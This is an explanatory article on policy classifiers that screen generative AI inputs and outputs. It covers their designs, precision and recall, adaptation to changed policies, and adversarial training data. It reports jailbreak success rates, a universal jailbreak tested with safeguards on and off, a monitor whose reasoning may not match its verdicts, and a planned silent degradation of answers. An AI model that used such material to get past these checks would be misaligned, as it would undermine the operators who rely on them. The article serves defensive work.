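# Policy Classifiers for Generative AI: Checking Text, Images, Audio and Video at Run Time

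## What a policy model does and where it sits

A policy model decides whether content complies with a policy, the written rules for what a service allows. Companies that offer generative AI run policy models alongside the model that generates the text or images, which is called the protected model. The policy model checks users' inputs, the protected model's outputs, or both.

A dedicated classifier is a policy model trained only to check content against a policy. It is usually small, and it returns a score or a label such as "unsafe". An operator can instead prompt a general-purpose model with the rules and ask it for a verdict. The distinction is not always clear. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models", which covers both approaches.

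### The path of a request

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic, sells a simple version of the whole arrangement, described in Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. The customer's application sends every request through a gateway, which first passes the prompt to Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier from Meta with eight billion parameters. The customer chooses in advance which hazard categories to check and whether the gateway should ignore, flag or block a match in each. A flagged prompt still goes to the protected model, but a blocked one does not, so the customer pays nothing for generation. In Liao's example, a user asks OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini how to steal company data unnoticed. Llama Guard classifies the prompt under non-violent crimes, and the user receives a notice that security settings blocked it. When a prompt passes, the gateway also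 runs the protected model's response through Llama Guard before the user sees any of it.

Checking the prompt alone would miss harm that appears only in the answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo.

The benefit of a second check varies considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that family of models, gives the recall of its checks (the share of violating content that they catch) on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, recall was 87.7% for the prompt check, 89.7% for the output check and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, it was 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Overall recall is higher than the recall of either check alone, so a conversation presumably counts as caught when either check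 flags it. If so, the prompt check caught about half of the biology cases that the output check missed, and almost none of the cybersecurity ones.

A service can also pause a response for a second check before deciding whether to block it. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI uses activation probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. When a probe detects a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending words to the user and runs a separate check, then blocks the response or lets it continue. The system can also escalate whatever a fast classifier flags within a conversation to a slower, more careful model. Across conversations, an account that passes a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then apply stricter blocking to the account, cut its access to biology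 or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it.

A system can block a request and still help the user. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fire, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at less than 5%. OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. *PRIME Guardrails*, a framework proposed in 2025, also uses a router to rewrite requests, removing the harmful part and keeping the rest.

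Developers must also decide whether to tell the user about the intervention, and this choice is contentious. Anthropic first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers silently when a prompt seemed aimed at building frontier language models. The protest was so strong that the company switched to a visible downgrade by the following evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

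### Refusal training and outside checks

Developers also train the protected model to refuse harmful requests. That training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the refusal is part of the model's own answer. An outside check doesn't change the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

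A trained model can respond in more ways than a filter that can only pass or stop a message. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training the model to either answer or refuse towards training it to give the most helpful answer that stays within the policy, an approach it calls safe-completions. The model can then answer a question about a virus in general terms and leave out the laboratory detail.

Trained refusals can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a mix of synthetic, real and red-team prompts about the most severe biology risks (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a safeguard to test it) and graded 94.3% of its responses as safe. On a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks, the same model resisted only 10.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, about two months newer, scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. OpenAI's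 *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes a similar gain on cybersecurity jailbreaks to new training methods, with Astra refusing 91.5% of requests compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusal training has improved very quickly, but OpenAI still kept its outside checks on Astra and added to them. An attacker can try again after each refusal, so even a failure rate of a few per cent can be exploited. One experiment in the GPT-5.6 card nearly isolates the effect of outside checks. OpenAI had found a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and tried it on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, about the same rate as the model reached without a jailbreak. In the first round of testing with safeguards on, it succeeded on 10.0%. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI adjusted the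 safeguards, although the company already knew about this attack.

A second layer helps only to the extent that it catches requests the first one misses. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". By contrast, the cybersecurity recall figures for GPT-5.6 show a second check that adds little because it misses mostly the same things as the first.

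A small classifier is also easier to revise than the large model it guards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. When the writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the question was sent to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

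### Scores, thresholds and the basic measures

The protein question was a false positive, a harmless item that the classifier flagged. A false negative is an item that violates the policy but that the classifier lets through. The balance between the two errors depends largely on where the operator sets the threshold.

Many classifiers return a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score is above a set threshold. Llama Guard has to begin its verdict with either "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word. Other tools return a separate score for each category of harm. Inan and colleagues reduce these to a single number by taking the highest, so content counts as unsafe if its score in any one category is above the threshold.

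Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 100 items, of which 10 violate the policy. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches: 8 / 10 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy: 8 / 16 = 50%.
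- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 8 / 90 = 8.9%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 61.5%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. This classifier wrongly flagged eight harmless items. Those eight make up half of its flags, so its precision is 50%. They are fewer than one in eleven of all the harmless items, and that share is the false positive rate. Precision would fall if violations were rarer in the traffic.

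The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because it can be high even for a program that never flags anything. The classifier gets 90 of the 100 items right (8 + 82), and so would such a program. The effect is far stronger on live traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled at OpenAI, so a program that never flagged self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. They met the same problem when they audited their human annotators, whose agreement with the auditors looked high because most items were harmless. For each category, they instead picked ten items that annotators had labelled as violating and ten that the model scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those with the auditors' labels as the truth.

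F1 can also mislead, because it gives precision and recall equal weight, which few services would do. Suppose the operator raises the threshold, and the classifier now flags six violating items and two harmless ones. Precision rises to 75%, recall drops to 60%, and F1 rises from 61.5% to 66.7%, even though the classifier now misses four violating items instead of two. That could be a bad trade for a service worried about weapons advice and a good one for a homework helper.

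### History: from keyword lists to Llama Guard

The earliest automatic filters compared text with a list of forbidden words. *PRIME Guardrails* notes that such filters are fast and need little computation, but users get round them easily. They also ignore context, though a word like "shooting" may be fine in a sports application and a problem elsewhere. The PRIME framework still uses word rules as one signal among several.

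In 2022 OpenAI described a classifier that learned from examples instead. Markov and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some of them graded by severity. The rules drew distinctions that no word list could, such as treating a hateful statement as a violation but not a quotation of it for commentary. Annotators labelled text according to these rules, and the team trained a model to predict whether a text fell into each of eight categories, the five broad ones plus three severe subtypes. OpenAI offered the classifier to developers through its Moderation endpoint. The team acknowledged that a single rulebook has limits, since "I will kill you" counts as violence under the taxonomy but may be unobjectionable in a novel.

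Meta followed with Llama Guard in December 2023, which it designed for chatbots. Inan and colleagues listed four faults in existing moderation tools. The tools did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI system answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. Developers could not retrain them because they had access only through a paid or limited interface, and the underlying models were small. Llama Guard was built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, about three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. The same model could assess either the user or the chatbot, depending on the wording of its instructions. Those instructions also contained the list of categories, so a developer could replace the list at run time. Meta released the weights for anyone to use.

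### What services use now

Both lines are still in use. Cloudflare's gateway runs a later version of Llama Guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models like those behind the Moderation endpoint as fast first filters in areas such as biology and self-harm. They run before a reasoning monitor, a policy model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same two steps, with activation probes added to the first. Anthropic uses dedicated classifiers for the riskiest subjects, and a weaker model answers the requests they block. OpenAI also searches for misuse offline, after conversations end. It warns that its live checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

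Many of the dedicated classifiers in these systems learn as the 2022 model did. In this traditional approach, OpenAI notes, the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". People write the rules and use them to label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns whatever separates the examples labelled unsafe from the others. If the labels are inconsistent, or the examples omit a case that the rules cover, the classifier has no written rules to use instead. Changing the policy requires retraining the classifier. For the biology update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules, took comments from experts, produced matching training data and retrained the classifier, which took several weeks in all.

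## How the policy reaches the classifier

Some developers avoid this retraining by passing some or all of the policy to the classifier with the content, so an operator can change a rule by editing text. There are three main designs. A fixed-taxonomy classifier learns its harm categories in training. The other two designs are policy-conditioned, meaning the classifier reads the policy at run time. The operator supplies that policy as a single yes/no question in one design and as a full set of written rules in the other.

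### Categories fixed in training

Fixed categories are the oldest of these designs, and developers still choose them. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations with AI assistants. It learned one policy in training, so it needs no policy prompt, and it generates no text. It therefore uses little enough compute to score every message. A classifier that processes a long policy uses more compute, even when the operator stores the processed policy and reuses it.

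The drawback is that the operator has to accept somebody else's definition of harm. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* notes that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Researchers' test sets also differ in what they label harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared labels from several benchmarks with policy definitions from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, and reversed some of the labels. It noted that the originals weren't necessarily wrong, because the datasets often assumed different policies. *Iris Content Guard* reports the best results of any specialised classifier on public benchmarks, after its developers filtered each benchmark for agreement with their own policy. That test is reasonable only for an operator who shares the policy.

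An operator can replace the list of categories in Llama Guard's prompt with a new policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled by hand under Bluesky's own categories. The Llama Guard model's F1 was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. Neither score is precise, because only 27 of the posts broke the rules, and Llama Guard was trained for chatbot conversations. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can accept a policy in its prompt without having learned to use it.

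*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the operator includes a list of labels in the input and a very small classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters, checks them all at once. The classifier supports 14 harm categories and 11 types of jailbreak. The operator can leave out a category that doesn't suit the service, but a new kind of harm would presumably still require training.

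### A yes/no question at run time

The French company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It is an open-weight classifier for text and images with three billion parameters. The operator writes the policy as a question, and the model answers yes or no. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, divide each request into three fields:

- The instruction sets the context and the strictness, for example by telling the model to flag borderline cases. It can also define what counts as unsafe.
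- The query is one yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- The document is the content to judge. It can be a prompt, a response, a prompt with its response, or an image with or without text.

In one example, the instruction is to moderate strictly, and the query is whether the response promotes physical violence. The document contains a user's question about making a weapon at home and the assistant's refusal. The correct answer is no, because the query concerns only the response. If the query were whether the user wants help with a weapon, the answer for the same document would be yes.

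Shieldstral also returns a score. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is -0.8. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(-0.8) is about 0.45, so s = 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.45) = 0.88. Mistral's threshold is 0.5, so the answer counts as yes. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 3.2 and 1.2 would also give 0.88. The score is above 0.5 exactly when z_yes is larger than z_no.

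The score shows how strongly the model favours "yes", so a high score does not always indicate harm. Some training questions have the form "Is this image safe from violence?", where a high score means that the image is fine. Each score also covers only one question, so an operator with ten rules has to run ten queries to find out which rule a message broke. A single broad question would not identify the rule.

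### A full written policy

SingGuard, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reads a whole list of rules. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, define its task as a function:

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

The content x consists of the user's query, any images and the assistant's response, if there is one to check. P is the active policy, a list of rules. The model returns a label y ("safe" or "unsafe") and the title c of the rule that the content triggered, or "Safe" if it triggered none. Optionally, the model also writes out its reasoning z, marking each rule in turn as hit, not hit or not applicable.

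Under this definition, the verdict depends only on the active rules. SingGuard has a default taxonomy of more than 80 types of risk, but a policy supplied at run time replaces it. If an operator supplies a single rule about medical advice, the correct label for a request to forge a passport is "safe". The operator therefore has full control, but loses protection against any risk the policy omits.

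OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight reasoning monitor for text, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator puts the policy in the system message, which is meant for standing instructions, and the content to check in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy start with instructions and definitions, then describe what violates the policy and what doesn't, and end with four to six short, labelled borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

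The guide includes a sample policy on spam with numbered rules. For example, an unsolicited advertisement for a course falls under SP2.a, and a phishing message falls under SP4.a. The operator can ask the model for a bare 0 or 1, the number of the rule, or a short rationale that cites the rules it applied. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's longer chain of thought can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was meant to interpret. An auditor therefore can't treat the chain of thought as a reliable record of how the model applied the rules.

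*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another classifier that accepts a free-form policy, which can list permitted content as well as forbidden content.

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens is best. Real policies are much longer. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's, so an operator would have to condense them heavily to reach that length and might lose exceptions. In their tests, adding detailed rules to Bluesky's category descriptions roughly halved the number of posts that general-purpose models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving Google's Gemini 3.5 earlier moderation decisions worked about as well as giving it the written policy, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60, but cost about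 three times as much.

OpenAI found that putting several policies in one prompt also reduces accuracy slightly. Its internal test gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels were right for all of them. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 43.6% of items and the larger one on 46.3%. This measure is harsh, because if there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92% of the time on each would score only 43%. Bai and colleagues likewise found it more reliable to check content against each rule separately than to combine the rules in one prompt. Shieldstral avoids the problem because its format takes one question at a time.

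### When a rule gains an exemption

OpenAI suggests that a video gaming forum might write its own policy on posts about cheating. Suppose the forum has a rule titled "Cheating" that bans posts about cheating software. A member writes, "The new aimbot locks on through walls. I met two players using it tonight and reported both." The post violates the rule as written, so SingGuard should return "unsafe" with the title "Cheating".

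The forum then adds a sentence: members may mention cheating software in order to report it or warn others. The correct output is now "safe", although the post hasn't changed. How the operator makes this change depends on the design:

| Design | How the operator adds the exemption | What the classifier returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Relabels the training examples and retrains the classifier | A label or score for a trained category |
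| Yes/no question | Rewords the query, for example to "Does this post promote cheating software or explain how to use it?" | A score for that question |
| Written policy | Adds the sentence to the rule | A label and the rule triggered, sometimes with reasoning |

A model trained on many posts about aimbots that were labelled as violations may keep flagging such posts even after the rule is edited to allow them. Bai and colleagues therefore included edits like this one in SingGuard's training data.

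### Tests with unfamiliar categories

To test whether Shieldstral could apply categories it hadn't learned, its developers wrote a second taxonomy with 52 leaf categories, the narrowest level. It covers many of the same topics as the training taxonomy, but none of the leaf categories match one to one. For example, the training taxonomy groups all crime together, while the test taxonomy separates property crime, cybercrime and drug crime.

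Each leaf category is paired with a sibling, such as physical violence with kidnapping. For that pair, a language model rewrote a harmless sentence twice, once to include physical violence and once to include kidnapping but no other violence. The classifier then had to decide whether each version contained physical violence. Both versions are harmful, so a classifier that reacts to harm in general will wrongly flag the kidnapping version.

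Shieldstral scored 91.3% F1 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. The OpenAI model is nearly seven times larger, and it wrote out its reasoning and received a separate policy prompt for each category. As a baseline, a program that always answers yes has perfect recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 66.7% if half the items match their question. The baseline may be higher, because about 62% of items matched in a separate validation set, where a model that flagged nothing was right 37.8% of the time. Always answering yes on that set would have scored 76.7% F1.

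If Shieldstral's precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 91.3% would mean that it missed about one matching item in eleven and that about one flag in eleven was wrong. Calvi and colleagues report much lower scores for some categories, including 77.9% for identity deception and 83.0% for kidnapping. gpt-oss-safeguard had a higher average than Shieldstral but scored 67.6% for defamation, where Shieldstral scored 91.9%. Llama Guard 4, which has fixed categories, scored 97.8% on the promotion of suicide, ahead of Shieldstral's 91.1%, but 0% on kidnapping. An operator with only a few rules should therefore look at the scores for those subjects rather than the average.

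The benchmark also doesn't test much of what an operator would do with a policy. It uses one fixed question for each category, so the scores don't show whether a different wording would change the verdict. The questions name types of harm and contain no exemptions like the one on the gaming forum. Language models generated all the test texts, and the rewriting method was close to the one that produced part of Shieldstral's training data, although the models and starting texts were different.

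### Tests with changed rules

SingGuard's developers tested changes to the policy itself. The 2,000 test items are split evenly between four cases. In each case the model receives a short list of active rules, some of them unrelated to the content. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard's slow mode, in which it reasons through the rules before answering, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model for text and images.

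| Content under the default policy | Active rules | Correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 0.5240 | 0.7580 |
| Safe | No rule forbids it | Safe | 0.9440 | 0.9160 |
| Unsafe | No rule forbids it any longer | Safe | 0.7380 | 0.7220 |
| Safe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 0.3800 | 0.5700 |
| Average | | | 0.6465 | 0.7415 |

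Half of the items should be flagged, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. SingGuard's average of 0.7415 is better than that, but far from reliable. It missed 43% of the content that was allowed until a new rule banned it. It also flagged nearly 28% of the content that the active rules no longer banned, slightly more than Qwen3-VL-8B did. All of its improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B comes from the two cases where the correct label is "unsafe". Recall in those cases rises from 45% to 66%, while the false positive rate in the other two also rises, from 16% to 18%.

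Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general-purpose model that also reasons before it answers, came closer, averaging 0.7085 on the same test. Although SingGuard's training data included rules with new exemptions, the test only adds and removes whole rules. SingGuard could therefore score higher or lower than these figures on a case like the gaming forum.

Mistral and Ant Group each measured their own model's ability to adapt on a test they had built themselves, and neither included the other's model. Their scores, an F1 of 91.3% on one test and an accuracy of 0.7415 on the other, can't be used to rank the models. Research on images has the same problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a classifier on one policy and tests it on others, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) checks whether the verdict on an image changes when the policy does, but each team built its own classifier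 as well as its own test.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a more revealing check on other developers' models, though they too were promoting a new classifier. They took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a dedicated classifier designed to read policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. With no policy at all, the models called almost everything safe. Apparently, including some rules was enough to keep many verdicts at "unsafe", even when none of those rules applied.

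The order of the rules also mattered. When the researchers rearranged the list without changing its content, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. They conclude that its specialised training had weakened its ability to reason about a policy, but one classifier is weak evidence for that, and they didn't test Shieldstral, SingGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Before relying on any policy-conditioned classifier, an operator could repeat both checks on content whose violated rule is already known.

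## Building adversarial training data

Labelling user traffic isn't enough to build a good training set, because violations are rare in real traffic, as Markov and colleagues found, and recent traffic contains few of the attacks people will try next. Developers therefore write difficult examples themselves or have language models write them. A classifier needs both harmful examples disguised as innocent content and innocent examples that look harmful.

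### From a written policy to labelled examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started from a "constitution", a policy that lists forbidden and allowed content. In the published example, which covers only chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how cleaning products work, and unrelated subjects such as gardening. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and fake IDs, because this classifier is meant to enforce only the chemical weapons policy.

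The lists become training data in five steps:

1. A language model writes user prompts for the categories on both lists. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to each prompt.
3. A prompted model finds and removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes declines, and a refusal stored as a harmful response would mislead the classifier.
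4. The developers make altered versions of the prompts and responses. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt, apply known jailbreak techniques, and combine several of these changes.
5. They add a separate pool of harmless prompts and responses, which they collected from outside contractors and not from users' conversations.

Nobody has to label these texts by hand, because each label follows from the instruction that produced the text. The alterations are meant to leave the label unchanged. A question about how soap removes grease is still harmless in Portuguese, or as a line for a chemist in a play. Both harmless and harmful examples are altered so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat an unusual format as proof of harm. Anthropic makes an exception for attempts to set up a coded way of communicating. It trains the input classifier to block them whatever the subject,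 because a classifier that sees only the response might not be able to decode it.

Altering a sample can also change its meaning by accident. *SingGuard* rechecks every translated sample under the same policy because translation can weaken harmful intent or change the correct label.

More training data and more ways of altering it generally improved Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers also did better when built on a model with only its initial training on text than on one already trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant had learned a definition of harm that conflicted with the constitution. For example, it might treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

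### Harmless examples near the boundary

To measure the value of the allowed list, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the data generated from it, but kept the fixed pool of harmless material. Including the generated data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because Anthropic limits how much harmless content the system may block. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, the operator has to raise the threshold for blocking to stay within the limit, and more attacks then pass.

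Removing any of the three parts of the allowed list (ordinary chemistry, unrelated harmless subjects and unrelated harmful subjects) made the classifiers worse. In early experiments, Anthropic reduced false positives by finding subjects that one version blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight prompt classifier that takes this idea much further. Its constitution has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. An invented example is the pair "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" and "How can I tell whether my flatmate is reading my messages?" A classifier that relies only on the words "flatmate" and "messages"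 will get one of them wrong.

The developers likewise included both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages, so that the classifier would not treat the language itself as a sign of an attack. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. It scored higher than every other open classifier in the comparison, including some more than 30 times its size. Because the comparison covers the whole training method, we can't tell from it how much the paired prompts contributed.

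### Public datasets in one format

Generating everything from a policy works well for a narrow subject. Mistral wanted Shieldstral to answer questions about almost any kind of harm, and began with public datasets on toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks and other subjects. These supplied 45.2 million text samples. (Images, which need a different approach, added another 4.5 million.)

The datasets disagree on what is harmful, and their formats differ. Some have only safe and unsafe labels, while others have dozens of categories. Mistral's developers wrote a separate program for each dataset that converts its labels to yes/no answers and adds an instruction matching how strict the original labels were. Jailbreak data gets a strict instruction, and data on the quality of responses gets a lenient one. The classifier can therefore read in its input how strict to be for each example. The developers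 also used a language model to write many versions of each instruction so that the classifier wouldn't depend on one wording.

The developers make several samples from each text by pairing it with different questions. For an insulting post about older people, the answer is "yes" to "Is this message unsafe?" and "Does this message insult people because of their age?" but "no" to "Does this message promote violence?" and "Does this message insult a religious group?" Each text violates few categories, so far more answers are "no" than "yes". To balance them, the developers repeat each "yes" sample with new wording. The 45.2 million samples therefore presumably contain far fewer distinct texts.

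Many labels in public datasets are also wrong. Mistral checked them with a second language model and removed samples where the model's label differed from the dataset's, either on whether the text was safe or on its category.

### Rewrites that separate similar rules

Public datasets rarely distinguish between closely related kinds of harm, so Mistral generated another 4.4 million samples to cover these distinctions. It wrote a taxonomy with 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories, then gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a sibling category. The model rewrote the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and wrote a question about each category.

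*Shieldstral* illustrates this with a violent text. Here is a milder, invented example, with plagiarism as the target and piracy as the sibling:

| Part of the example | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe original | "I finished my history essay last night." | |
| Rewrite | "I finished my history essay last night by copying my cousin's and putting my name on it." | |
| Question about the target | "Does this text describe presenting someone else's work as one's own?" | Yes |
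| Question about the sibling | "Does this text describe downloading films or music illegally?" | No |

The rewrite forms one training sample with the first question and another with the second. Since the text is identical, the classifier can get both right only by using the question. Mistral's test with unfamiliar categories instead keeps the question fixed and changes the text.

The developers can use the taxonomy to create more samples without generating more rewrites. For example, a text that describes plagiarism also describes a misuse of intellectual property, so they can pair it with a question about the broader class and the answer "yes".

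### Results after each training stage

Mistral used a validation set to compare versions of the model and measure the effect of each stage. The same language models generated both this set and the training data, so the scores below aren't comparable with Shieldstral's 91.3% F1 on the test set.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
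| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged checkpoints | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The untrained model flagged nothing, so its F1 is 0. After training on public data, the classifier made few wrong flags but missed more than half of the matching items. Generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points, but it also had a drawback that F1 largely doesn't reflect.

The published figures suggest a false positive rate of about 50%, up from under 10% after training on public data alone. About 622 of every 1,000 validation items match their question and 378 don't. With a recall of 95.0%, the classifier catches 591 of the matching items. If 75.9% of its flags are correct, it flags about 779 items in all, including 188 of the 378 that don't match. Its F1 of 84.4% is less than eight points above what a program that always answers "yes" would score.

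The last stage fixed most of this without further training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and Mistral combined three of them. The checkpoint trained on public and generated data received a weight of 0.6, the one trained only on public data 0.3, and the ordinary instruction-following version of the base model 0.1. Mistral merged them in pairs with spherical linear interpolation, a method from computer animation. For two sets of weights a and b with an angle θ between them, and a share t for b, the result is:

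merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) · a + sin(tθ) · b] / sin θ

The formula follows the arc between a and b instead of the straight line, although the two paths are nearly the same when the angle is small. Merging reduced the estimated false positive rate from about 50% to about 12%, but it also reduced recall from 95.0% to 85.7%. Adding only the instruction-following model raised F1 from 84.4% to just 84.6%, so almost all of the improvement in F1 depended on bringing back the public-data checkpoint.

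Merging also recovered some of the performance lost on ordinary moderation. The version trained on public data had an F1 of 88.5% on the validation split of Aegis v2, a public safety dataset. Generated data lowered this to 87.1%, and merging raised it to 88.0%. Mistral chose the merge after comparing versions on these same validation sets, so the merged model's scores may be slightly too high.

### The same item under different policies

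Shieldstral's training data varies the question asked about a text. Ant Group's developers instead change the rules and then relabel the content. Part of SingGuard's training set pairs the same content with several versions of a policy. The full set has about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images.

The developers widen or narrow a rule, add exemptions, change what evidence or intent it requires, or change which rule takes priority. The label can then change in either direction or stay the same. The gaming forum's rule against posts about cheating software can illustrate all four cases, with invented edits:

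| Post | Edit to the rule | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I met two players using the new aimbot and reported both." | Exempts posts that report cheating | Unsafe | Safe |
| The same post | New wording with the same meaning | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "This mouse reloads for me automatically." | Extends the ban to cheating hardware | Safe | Unsafe |
| The same post | Extends the ban to selling accounts | Safe | Safe |

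Cases where editing a rule leaves the label the same are also important, because without them the classifier could learn that any edit reverses the answer.

A language model also proposes completely new rules for existing content, such as rules on health or financial advice. Other models check that each new rule is clear, general and different from the existing ones. Before training, a final check tests whether the new label agrees with the policy, and the developers discard or revise samples that fail.

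SingGuard also varies how its training data presents the policy. An example may include all the rules, a few of them, only their titles, or several rules merged into one. This should make the classifier less likely to depend on the order of the rules, a weakness that Li and colleagues found in DynaGuard.

This training helped, but it didn't make SingGuard reliable. On Ant Group's test with changed rules, its accuracy was 0.7090 after supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, and 0.7415 after a second and final stage of training. It still did worst on content that a new rule had just banned, although its training data included examples of that change.

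### Rewards for matching expert judgments

SingGuard's second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used a related method to train Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI gave Safety Reasoner labelling tasks based on a policy and rewarded it "for mirroring correct judgments from human experts".

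Safety Reasoner is rewarded when its verdict on a text under a given policy matches the expert's. OpenAI says this training taught the model how a policy leads to a judgment. However, the reward it describes is for the judgment, so a correct verdict reached by poor reasoning could presumably be rewarded too.

OpenAI doesn't give a formula for the reward, but Ant Group does for SingGuard:

R = 0.8 × R_binary + 0.2 × R_category

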